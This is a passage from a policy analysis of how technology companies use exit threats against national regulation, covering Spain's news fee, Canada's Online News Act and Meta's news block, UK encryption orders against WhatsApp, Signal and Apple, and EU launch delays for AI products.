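Readers replaced some of the news they had lost, but they read less breaking news, less hard news and less about subjects their favourite newspapers covered poorly. Small publishers accounted for most of the fall in traffic. In the 2017 version of their paper, Athey and colleagues found no significant change in large publishers' overall traffic.

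A second study, *What Do News Aggregators Do* (2019), used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes at affected outlets with changes at unaffected ones over the same period. It estimated that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%. The first study suggests a smaller drop, because a 10% fall among Google News users alone should produce a smaller fall among all readers. The two studies measure different things (visits and pages), and Microsoft's users may not be typical of Spain, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

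The uneven losses may help explain why the fee lasted so long. The association of large newspaper publishers had campaigned for it, and its members had little reason to ask for repeal if their traffic was holding up. Small publishers lost readers because of the policy but had less influence over it.

Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after Spain had put the EU's 2019 copyright directive into national law in a form that let each publisher deal with Google directly. Spain gave way on the point that had made Google leave, although publishers kept a right to seek payment. The closure alone had not brought about this change in nearly seven years, and it took an EU-wide reform to do so.

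### What Canada's law required

Canada's Online News Act (Bill C-18) became law in June 2023. It required the largest platforms, in practice Google and Meta, to bargain with Canadian news businesses over payment. If talks failed, the dispute went to final-offer arbitration, as in Australia.

These duties applied to a platform that made news available to people in Canada. Under the Act, a platform did so if it reproduced any part of an article or helped people get to it, for instance by indexing it, ranking it or just linking to it.

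The drafters included links because search engines and social networks rarely publish whole articles, and a law about copied text would have missed most of what Google and Meta do with news. But this also meant that a company could avoid paying by removing all links and extracts, as it could under Australia's 2021 Code.

A platform could also avoid arbitration under the Act by applying for an exemption to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator. To qualify, its own agreements with publishers had to meet certain criteria. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Taylor Owen, a media scholar at McGill University, told a parliamentary hearing that the bill had accountability and transparency tools the Australian law lacked. Canada's published criteria also left less room for private understandings than the Australian law, which let the Treasurer decide which platforms to designate.

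The bill also banned platforms from unjustly discriminating against a news business or giving anyone an undue preference. In its brief to the Senate, Meta asked legislators to delete these provisions, or at least limit them to intentional conduct. As in Australia, the ban did not stop a platform from dropping every publisher at once.

### Why Google paid and Meta left

Google and Meta both threatened to remove news in Canada. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company would "remove links to Canadian news" from its Search, News and Discover products in Canada, according to The Week's *Meta's Canadian news blockade is about more than just money*. Meta began its block in August 2023, months before the law took effect, while Google kept negotiating.

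According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill, Google objected to the ban on undue preference, the widening of the group of publishers it might have to pay, and the exemption criteria, which it said exposed it to "uncapped liability". Google also wanted to negotiate with one collective body instead of making deals with each publisher.

In November 2023 Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective, an arrangement that met two of those demands. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says that the sum rises with inflation and that Google received a five-year exemption from the Act in return. The Canadian Journalism Collective distributes the money, and nearly two-thirds of it goes to print media, according to the Western Standard.

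Google's annual payment of C$100 million is about C$2.40 for each person in Canada. Google also closed News Showcase, its programme for paying publishers, in Canada, so some of the C$100 million replaced money it was already spending there. Publishers gained a predictable income but lost the chance to have an arbitrator decide what their news was worth to Google.

The companies behaved differently mainly because, as in Australia, news was worth more to Google than to Meta. Someone who searches Google for "wildfire evacuation Kelowna" wants a specific answer and might try Bing if Google left out every Canadian news site, whereas few people open Facebook to find a particular article.

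Google could withdraw more easily in Spain than in Canada because the Spanish fee applied to a separate service, which Google could close without damaging Search. The Canadian Act covered links in Search itself. Removing them would have damaged Search, but Google might still have done it if the required payments had been high enough. The government could not be sure how high that was, so the threat helped Google obtain a fixed price.

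### What happened on Facebook

Researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a joint project of McGill and the University of Toronto, published two studies of the block. The first, *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024), covers Facebook posts from 1 June to 31 December 2023, starting about ten weeks before the block. The posts came from 987 pages belonging to Canadian news outlets, 183 pages run by politicians, advocacy groups and commentators, and 589 public groups that discussed politics or local affairs.

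The researchers compared averages from before and after the block. "Engagement" in the table means reactions, comments and shares.

| Measure on Facebook | After the block, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Posts by national news outlets | Down 37% |
| Posts by local news outlets | Down 53% |
| Engagement with national outlets | Down 64% |
| Engagement with local outlets | Down 85% |
| Engagement with politicians and commentators | No discernible effect |
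| Posts and reactions in political and community groups | No change |

Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September, but people in the groups kept talking. To check whether a few enthusiasts were posting more to make up for members who had left, the researchers counted the individual posters in a sample of 60 groups. That number did not change significantly either.

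Some members got around the block by posting screenshots of articles. There were fewer screenshots than there had been links, but they attracted about as much engagement in total. Screenshots kept discussion going on Facebook, so the company retained part of the benefit of having news, but they sent no readers to newspapers' websites, where publishers could show advertisements or sell subscriptions.

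The researchers also checked whether unreliable sites had replaced the missing news. In political groups, links to sites on a list of known misinformation sources fell from 2.8% of all links to 1.4%. This is mildly reassuring, though counting links misses false claims that people make in their own words or in pictures.

The study has no comparison group of unaffected Facebook users, so it can't rule out that activity would otherwise have risen in the autumn, when politics resumes after the summer. It also measures posts and reactions, not the time people spend looking at the screen, which Meta's advertising income depends on. But the researchers chose groups because they had often shared Canadian news. If losing links had driven people away from Facebook, the drop in activity should have appeared in those groups first.

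### What happened to the outlets

The second study, *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024), looked at outlets across social media and surveyed the public a year after the block began. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms did not make up for the loss, so the outlets' total engagement on social media was down 43%. The researchers estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer pieces of news a day on Meta's two services.

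If losing 85% of the outlets' engagement on Meta's services cut their total social media engagement by 43%, those services must have supplied about half of the total beforehand, or more if engagement elsewhere grew.

Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212, or about 30%, had stopped posting there. Some may have kept publishing on their own sites and decided that social media was no longer worth an employee's time. Engagement is also an imperfect guide to income, since a person can "like" a headline without visiting the outlet's site.

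Only 22% of Canadians knew that news was blocked on Facebook and Instagram. Even among people who said they got news there, most didn't know. About 36% of Canadian users said they still came across news or news links on the two services through screenshots and other workarounds. In the first study's spring survey of 2,127 people, a third of Canadians had still named Facebook or Instagram as places they followed politics and current affairs.

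### Who felt the loss

Meta appears to have lost almost nothing by blocking news in Canada, so it can continue the block indefinitely. Its own claim that Canadian user numbers have risen is consistent with this.

Publishers lost much more. Before the block, Meta estimated that its services sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks in a year, worth C$230 million, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2022), which reposts news articles. Meta was trying to show that publishers already benefited from Facebook, so it had an incentive to make the figure large. But even at half that value, the lost clicks would have cost publishers about C$115 million a year, more than Google now pays. In an auditor's report on the first year of Google's payments, published in October 2026, some recipients complained that they "made more money" before news disappeared from some social media.

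The block therefore did most of its damage to the news outlets the law was meant to help, and most voters did not notice. Meta could not count on angry users as Uber had, so the block put little direct pressure on the government, but it put little pressure on Meta either. Unifor, a union that represents media workers, cites a poll in which 80% of Canadians said foreign web giants should share revenue with local media, though it is much easier to say so in a poll than to give up Instagram over it.

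The government could try to enforce the Act against Meta anyway. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, argues that Ottawa should hold Meta to the law and not let it choose which organisations to deal with. Screenshots are one possible basis for a case. Another is that Meta still lets some smaller Canadian outlets post news, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026). By the blogger's count in late November, 290 days had passed since the CRTC received a legal challenge over this.

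A ruling against Meta would not necessarily lead to payments for news outlets, because Meta could respond by filtering news more strictly. It has already shown that it can operate without the major outlets, and losing the smaller ones would presumably affect it even less.

### Trade talks as a substitute for exit

Canada also had a digital services tax, which would have taken 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, above a threshold. Like Australia's 2026 levy, the tax would have applied even if a company blocked news.

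President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. Canada announced on 29 June that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed. Technology companies had not needed to withdraw anything from Canada to get the tax rescinded.

As in the Australian dispute, the threat of tariffs cost the companies almost nothing, and here it served the same purpose as an exit threat. A tariff threat can also succeed against large, rich countries, where a threat to leave is hardest to believe.

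Streaming companies benefited from a similar retreat. The CRTC had decided that foreign streamers such as Netflix should spend 15% of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programmes. In June 2026 the government announced that it would reverse the decision and offer C$600 million in public money instead. After trade talks collapsed that August, the Bloc Québécois leader, Yves-François Blanchet, called on the government to restore both the digital services tax and the streamers' contributions (Collins, 2026, *Culture change*).

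But trade talks also cover steel, cars, dairy and much else, and can fail for reasons unrelated to technology, as seems to have happened to Meta in 2026.

On 20 July Trump ordered additional 50% tariffs on certain Canadian goods, complaining of discrimination against American products. The goods were mainly dairy products, alcoholic drinks and vehicles (闫, 2026, *US to impose additional 50% tariff on certain Canadian goods*). Trump announced a deal in August, pending the final documents, but the talks collapsed three days later and the tariffs took effect. They covered about US$20 billion of goods, and Canada announced retaliation against American goods of the same value.

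Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026) reports that the two governments blamed each other. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Washington had made unfair last-minute changes that would have weakened Canada's protections for its culture and the French language, among other things, but did not give details. Politico's unnamed sources pointed to American tariffs on heavy trucks. Neither explanation mentions the Online News Act, though "culture" could include it.

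### The reported deal with Meta

Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the company would be happy to restore news if Ottawa exempted it from paying publishers, as The Logic's *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act* reported. Carney had already hinted in August that he might change the law. Asked whether he was considering an alternative to the Act or rescinding it so that Meta would lift its block, he said this was "part of our thinking around" the reach of local news, according to Unpublished's *Carney suggests he's considering rescinding Online News Act*.

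The government's public position became firmer in January 2026, when the heritage minister's spokesperson told The Logic (2026) that the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the Act. But two unnamed sources in the same article said officials were discussing possible changes with Meta.

In early November Curran said on the record that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, quoted her remarks from Politico and read them as a pressure tactic. That seems plausible, because saying publicly that a deal is coming makes publishers worry about being left out and encourages American negotiators to ask for one. Two days before her remarks appeared, Collins (2026), in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*, had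 reported that an industry group representing Google, Meta and others was asking the White House to press Canada to scrap the Act.

The details of a possible bargain rest on much weaker evidence. On 17 November Politico, citing one unnamed official, reported that Canada and Meta had been close to an agreement before the August collapse. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) summarises the terms:

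- Meta would stop blocking news in Canada.
- It would pursue commercial deals with publishers.
- It would fund two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective.
- In return, it would receive an exemption under the Online News Act.

The commercial deals would probably concern AI. Howardalaw expects Meta to license articles for its AI products, as it already does with Reuters, News Corp and *Le Monde*, and to choose which Canadian publishers to pay. Meta would largely set the price. Publishers without a deal would get their Facebook traffic back but no payment.

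When asked about the report, the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the discussions with Meta were confidential, which suggests that there have been discussions but confirms none of the terms. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, said he was confident that the deal was only a rumour. After meeting Miller's office in August, he saw "zero evidence" of a shift away from the Act (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*). But Deegan was not in the trade talks, and he said only about half a dozen Canadians know what happened in them.

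There is no sign of a concluded deal as of early December 2026. In a letter dated 2 December, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor's president, Lana Payne, asked Miller to reject a "potential deal" unless Meta offered publishers fair compensation. She argued that any agreement worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. BNN Bloomberg reported in *Conversations on trade with U.S. officials haven't stopped* (2026) that formal trade negotiations had not resumed by mid-September, though officials were still talking.

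### Public money instead of platform money

In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) counts about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 federal budget. This includes the C$600 million connected with streaming, which is for one year, and about C$500 million in tax credits for journalists' wages. The government extended those credits to broadcasters and permanently doubled a fund for local journalism.

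Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a long-standing critic of the Online News Act, concludes that the government has largely abandoned its strategy of making web giants pay. This slightly overstates the case, because Google is still paying and the Act remains in force, but policy is clearly moving in that direction. The wage credits alone cost about five times what Google contributes each year, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

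The subsidies also make it easier for ministers to accept an exemption for Meta. If taxpayers cover part of publishers' wage bills, an exemption does less damage to newsrooms, and ministers have less reason to hold out for Meta's money.

### Did the block defeat the law, or did Washington?

One reading is that the block deserves the credit. Geist warned in 2023 that the law could "devastate" some Canadian outlets, and he now lists Meta's withdrawal among its foreseeable failures. Meta has paid nothing under the Act for more than three years, during which publishers lost a large part of their audience. Carney's 2025 remark fits this reading because it was about getting local news to more people, not about tariffs.

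The other reading is that the block led to a stalemate, which trade pressure then broke. The government left the Act alone for two years while publishers lost traffic. It became more willing to talk after Trump returned to office and began attacking foreign laws that affect American technology companies. Canada's retreats on the digital services tax and the streaming contributions are good evidence for this reading, since no company had switched off a service over either.

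The reported terms suggest that the block gave Meta something to offer and that the negotiations with Washington gave Canada a reason to accept it. If Canada were simply making a concession to Washington, it might repeal the Act, as the industry group asked, which would also free Google. The proposal Politico described would exempt only Meta, which in exchange would mainly restore the news it had blocked. This interpretation depends on a single unnamed official's account, and different terms could change it.

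The block is the safer explanation for why Meta has not paid, because Meta did not need American pressure to remove links in 2023. Trade pressure better explains why ministers might now make that outcome official. Miller said in November that the news and streaming laws "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would", which fits either explanation.

"Defeat" is also too strong a word while Google keeps paying. Its exemption expires in 2029, and if Meta can carry news before then without paying under the Act, Google will have a strong argument for paying less when the exemption is renewed.

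## United Kingdom: encrypted services and orders to weaken them

Encrypted services can't adapt to one country's law as easily as Facebook, where Meta could remove news in Canada without changing what anyone in France saw. This has led to two disputes in Britain, one over a scanning power in the Online Safety Bill of 2023 and one over a secret order that the Home Office gave Apple in 2025.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message doesn't have the key, so it can't read the message, check it for illegal images or give the police a readable copy.

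If WhatsApp had to scan messages on British phones, the scan could also take in what people in Berlin or Lagos wrote to their British friends. If a service builds a secret means of access, hackers can look for it and other governments can demand to use it.

Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that 98% of its users were outside the UK and that "there isn't a way to change it in just one part of the world", according to TechSpot's *WhatsApp and Signal would leave the UK rather than comply*. The second claim is too strong if taken literally, since Meta could write a separate app for British phones. But that app would still weaken the privacy of everyone who talked to a British user.

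### The 2023 threats

The bill allowed Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a messaging service to look for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. The most discussed method was client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it. Supporters call it the only way to find such material on encrypted services, while many security researchers say it defeats the purpose of encryption.

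In February 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that the service "would absolutely, 100% walk" if the Online Safety Bill compromised its encryption (UKTN, *Signal to exit UK if Online Safety Bill harms encryption*, 2023). Signal makes only a messaging app, so this was a threat of full exit, whereas losing WhatsApp in Britain would have been a partial withdrawal for Meta.

Cathcart also framed his threat differently, saying WhatsApp would rather have Britain block it than weaken its security. To block it, Ofcom would have had to ask a court to restrict access, and officials would have taken the blame for cutting off an app that most British adults use. Iran had recently blocked WhatsApp, but Cathcart said no liberal democracy had ever done so.

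In April the heads of several encrypted apps, including both of these, wrote that the bill would embolden "hostile governments who may seek to draft copycat laws" (IAPP's *Encrypted chat app executives pen letter opposing UK Online Safety Bill* (2023)). The companies were worried about setting a precedent, though in this case they feared demands from dictatorships more than bills from other regulators.

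The government answered that the bill "in no way represents a ban on end-to-end encryption", according to The Week's *Online Safety Bill*. On 6 September 2023, when the bill was almost through Parliament, the junior minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and where a tool had met accuracy standards.

Many people took this as a retreat, because nobody had shown a scanner that left end-to-end encryption intact. Ministers denied that their policy had changed and left the power in the bill. Later that month, Whittaker repeated that Signal would leave "the U.K. or any jurisdiction" rather than add a back door (Werdmuller, 2023, *Meredith Whittaker reaffirms that Signal would leave UK if forced*).

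### The power that stayed in the Act

The scanning power is now section 121 of the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's annual report to Parliament on the power (Ofcom, 2026) describes two kinds of notice the regulator can issue. One requires a company to use a particular accredited tool, and the other to make its best efforts to develop or find one. Both can cover private messages when the target is child abuse material. For terrorist content, Ofcom can only require an accredited tool, and only for public posts.

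Before issuing either kind of notice, Ofcom must obtain an expert's report, warn the company, hear its objections and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

The power was not active in 2025 because the government had not yet set the accuracy standards, which it published on 4 September 2026. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any tool. There is also no sign that Ofcom has issued a notice. The second kind of notice does not depend on an accredited tool, so Ofcom may be closer to being able to use the power than the lack of one suggests.

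Accreditation won't settle the argument about encryption either, because Ofcom says in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) that it will consider the risks to an encrypted service when it decides whether to issue a notice, not when it accredits the tool. Campaigners expect to fight any notice in court. Index on Censorship argues in *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) that notices would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach the European Convention on Human Rights.

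Signal and WhatsApp therefore never had to decide whether to leave. They got a ministerial assurance and more than three years without a scanning order, although some of that delay came from the time it took to write standards. The government kept its power to order scanning and can still try to use it.

### Apple's secret order

In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Recipients may not reveal these notices, but *The Washington Post* reported Apple's on 7 February.

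The order concerned Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally encrypts iCloud backups and photos but keeps the keys, so it can open an account when the law requires. When a customer turns on ADP, only their own devices hold the keys to most of their iCloud data, so Apple cannot decrypt that data.

According to FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), the order covered Apple's users worldwide. Later that February Apple stopped offering ADP to new customers in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. WhatsApp asked to join the case, but the tribunal refused.

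Withdrawing ADP in Britain could not have satisfied a worldwide order, because Apple would still have had no keys for ADP users in other countries. The demand's reach beyond Britain brought in the US government. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered a legal review. On 19 August 2025 the US announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*.

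By October, however, the *Financial Times* was reporting a second order, this time limited to British users. American pressure seems to have protected Americans but not British customers. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, said the narrower scope "doesn't make it any better", but it does affect the bargaining, because Washington has less reason to object to an order that covers only Britons.

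Under a British-only order, Apple's withdrawal of ADP also gave the Home Office much of what it wanted and harmed Apple's own customers. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple "effectively complied" by removing ADP. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most British accounts and can open them for the police. By contrast, when Meta blocked news in Canada, publishers lost money and the government did not get what it wanted.

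After the tribunal dismissed its first case, Apple brought a second, according to an August announcement by Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own challenge. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after almost two years in which ministers would neither confirm nor deny it. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, new British customers still could not turn on ADP, but Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

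### When a small market can cost a company its large ones

Encrypted messaging, like the products behind the Brussels effect, is very hard to split into separate versions for different countries. The cost of complying (c) therefore depends on a company's worldwide business, while the profit it would give up by leaving (V) comes from one country.

Suppose a messaging app earns $1 billion a year worldwide, 2% of it from Britain, and a weakened version drives away 5% of the users it affects. If the change affects only Britain, complying costs $1 million a year and leaving costs $20 million, so the company complies. If the change affects everyone, complying costs $50 million and the company should leave. Under a worldwide change, leaving costs less than complying once the company expects to lose more than 2% of its users, even before it counts the precedent cost (k).

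British users may earn the company more than the average user does. If each earned it three times as much as a user elsewhere, Britain would supply about 6% of the profit and leaving would cost about $58 million. The company would then stay unless the precedent cost was high enough to make leaving cheaper.

The one-in-twenty figure is the least reliable number in this example. Most Canadians did not notice that Meta had removed news, and many WhatsApp users might not notice a change to its encryption. Signal's users are different, because privacy is the main reason to choose it over an app that more of their friends already have. Under the same order, WhatsApp could lose a few percent of its users and Signal could lose most of its own.

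Signal is also a non-profit funded largely by donations, so it has no British advertising revenue to protect and no shareholders to object to losing a market. Leaving would end its usefulness to people in Britain, which matters to its mission but is not a source of income. Its threat is therefore easier to believe than Meta's.

Public promises strengthen such threats. After saying "100%", Whittaker could not comply without losing the trust of users who had believed her. Apple has written that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. Reputation has affected Apple's decisions before. In 2021 it announced a system for scanning phones for child abuse images, then shelved it the next year after criticism, though no government had forced it to announce or shelve the plan.

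Threats over ordinary costs have gone differently. Ofcom proposed to fund its online safety work with fees of about 0.02% of large companies' worldwide revenue, or $20 million a year for a company with $100 billion in revenue. Google warned that this could drive services out of the UK, according to City AM's *Musk and Google warn UK on tech exodus over safety rules*. X made a similar complaint. Ofcom still published its first list of invoiced companies in October 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. X had evidently stayed in the UK, since Ofcom (2026) said that same month that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content.

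Some companies leave over British safety rules. Reed Smith notes that Ofcom approached 25 adult and messaging services it considered high risk, and that several blocked British users while several others began adopting a tool for detecting intimate images shared without consent. The services that left probably earned little in Britain.

### The government's case, and how much Apple's withdrawal proves

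The British government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that online accounts should be no different. It says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the help it has given the police for years. That claim has some merit, since Apple introduced ADP in Britain only in early 2023 and could open most iCloud backups before then. The government also says that such decisions belong with elected ministers and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

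That is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't make the change any easier to confine to Britain. A company may still leave rather than obey an order that the government has every right to issue.

Apple's conduct is weak evidence that it would leave Britain. It removed one free, optional setting and kept selling phones, much as it has sold phones in the EU while holding back AI features there. Leaving would have meant giving up all its sales in a large, rich market. The episode shows only that Apple will drop a feature rather than build a back door.

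The Apple case also shows that some services are easier to divide by country than others. Each iCloud account belongs to one customer, so Apple could turn ADP off for UK customers and leave it on for everyone else. A messaging company has no equivalent option, because its users talk to each other across borders.

Canada may test an exit threat, which Britain has not done. In May 2026, Signal threatened to leave the country over Bill C-22, which would make communications providers keep records of who contacted whom and when. In June, the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, cut the retention period from a year to six months. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal* (2026) reports that Signal still refuses to comply. Signal stores only a user's phone number and the times they joined and last connected, so even the shorter period would force it to collect records it does not have.

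The minister's spokesman says the bill would not require companies to decrypt messages or build back doors. But Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that on 3 December the Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have ruled out compelled decryption under part of the bill, then passed the bill 58 to 6. The bill now returns to the House of Commons with modest amendments. The concession on retention was small, and most senators evidently did not think the risk of losing Signal justified a larger one.

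### Which AI rules would be similar

A frontier developer usually serves customers in many countries with the same model. The model's abilities depend largely on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some rules would require a developer to change or expose these weights, while others would affect only how it runs the service in one country. The rules below are hypothetical.

| National rule | Can the developer confine the effect to that country? | Likely harm to users elsewhere |
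|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No need, since one document serves everywhere | None |
| Block certain answers for local users | Yes, with a filter | Little or none |
| Retrain the model to change its behaviour | Only by running a separate version | A worse product, if everyone shares the model |
| Give officials a hidden way past the safeguards | Partly | Weaker security if others find it |
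| Hand over a copy of the weights | No | Serious if the copy leaks |

An order to retrain a model is probably closer to Apple's case than to WhatsApp's, despite its resemblance to the latter. A conversation with a chatbot normally involves only one person, so a developer could offer a separate version in one country without affecting anyone abroad. It would have to pay to train, test and run that version, which might be worthwhile for Britain but not for Luxembourg. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download can't confine a version to one country, because it can't control where the copies go.

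Orders to weaken safeguards could harm a developer even if it can limit who uses the weakened model. Suppose a government demanded a version that would help its security services design cyberattacks. The developer could restrict access to a few officials, but the attacks could hit its customers in other countries, and other governments might ask for the same version. A company that sells its models partly on their safety would also damage its reputation, as Signal would by adding a back door. A threat to withdraw would then be worth taking seriously in all but the largest markets.

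A rule that is hard to confine to one country does not by itself make leaving attractive. If one country required safety tests before release, the developer would test the same model it sells everywhere, but its foreign customers would lose nothing except perhaps some time. A duty to publish a safety framework, a document describing how a developer assesses and limits dangerous capabilities, is even easier to meet. It takes staff time and may expose the company to penalties if it breaks its own commitments. If ten more countries copied the duty, the developer could send most of them the same document, so k would be small too.

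## European Union: AI products launched late or held back

The largest American technology companies still sell in the European Union, but they have released some new products there weeks or months later than in the United States and withheld a few entirely. These delays do the companies little harm. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

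Companies usually blame one of three EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for using personal data, which is difficult for developers who train models on text about millions of people. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", a small group of very large platforms. For example, it requires Apple to open iPhone features to rival products if Apple's own products use them. The AI Act regulates AI directly, but its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply only in August 2025.

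### Launch dates since 2023

The delay in this table runs from the US release to the EU release.

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Delay | Law the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 21 Mar 2023 | 21 Mar 2023 | 13 Jul 2023 | 114 days | Data protection |
| Threads | 5 Jul 2023 | 6 Jul 2023 | 14 Dec 2023 | 162 days | DMA |
| Meta AI | 27 Sep 2023 | 9 Oct 2024 | 20 Mar 2025 | 540 days | Data protection |
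| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 4 Mar 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 days | None named at launch |
| iPhone Mirroring | Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 | Not by Sep 2025 | Over a year | DMA |
| ChatGPT Advanced Voice | 24 Sep 2024 | Before the EU | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 days | None named at launch |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 Sep 2024 | 25 Sep 2024 | Licence withheld | – | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence, iPhone | 28 Oct 2024 | 11 Dec 2024, in British English | 31 Mar 2025 | 154 days | DMA |
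| Sora | 9 Dec 2024 | 28 Feb 2025 | 28 Feb 2025 | 81 days | None named at launch |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | 5 Apr 2025 | Licence withheld | – | Unclear EU rules |
| Live Translation, AirPods | 15 Sep 2025 | 15 Sep 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 88 days | DMA |
| Siri AI, iPhone | 14 Sep 2026 | No delay announced | No date given in June 2026 | – | DMA |

Bard is the former name of Google's chatbot Gemini. Meta AI is the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Sora makes videos from written descriptions. Threads is a social network, not an AI product, but it was subject to the same law as Apple's features.

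Among the products that eventually launched in the EU, the median wait was about 100 days. The typical wait is probably shorter, since these are the cases that made the news. No company in the table blamed the AI Act alone. The closest case is Advanced Voice. Outside commentators suspected that the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions at work and school had delayed it, but that ban did not take effect until February 2025.

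### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, ordered it on 30 March 2023 to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from signing up, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. Ten days before the order, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

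OpenAI had 20 days to answer and risked a fine of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and refunded recent subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would defer to the Italian government, though he thought the company was already following privacy law.

In mid-April the Garante published a list of what it wanted, most of it by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it, with these changes:

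- a fuller privacy notice, which also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data had helped to train it
- a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training
- a way to have false information about oneself deleted, since OpenAI said it could not yet correct it
- a screen asking users to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent

The Garante also compromised. It refused to let OpenAI rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, but it allowed the company to claim a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. It also let OpenAI delete inaccurate personal data instead of correcting it, and gave the company until the autumn to introduce real age checks. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, so Italians got back the same ChatGPT with new forms and notices.

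The Italian economy lost little in the meantime. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around it. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but the Garante is independent of ministers and kept to its demands.

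OpenAI had even less Italian revenue at stake, and could easily have stayed away if Italy had been its only concern. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024 over the same matters, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the period concerned, which implies revenue of roughly €800,000. It said it would appeal.

The prospect of action elsewhere in Europe gave OpenAI a reason to return to Italy. OpenAI had no EU headquarters then, so any national regulator could have issued its own order, and in April 2023 the regulators formed a joint task force on ChatGPT. Other countries were already considering action, and staying out of Italy would not have stopped them, so fear of setting a precedent gave OpenAI little reason to stay away. It could also use one set of forms and notices in all of these countries. From February 2024 OpenAI provided ChatGPT in the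 EU through an Irish subsidiary, which made the Irish regulator its main supervisor and reduced the risk of another surprise order from a single national regulator.

### How often language models arrive late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, a British research institute, has the best count of delays. Its researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

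The researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The total of 68 cases apparently counts a release twice if it was affected in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

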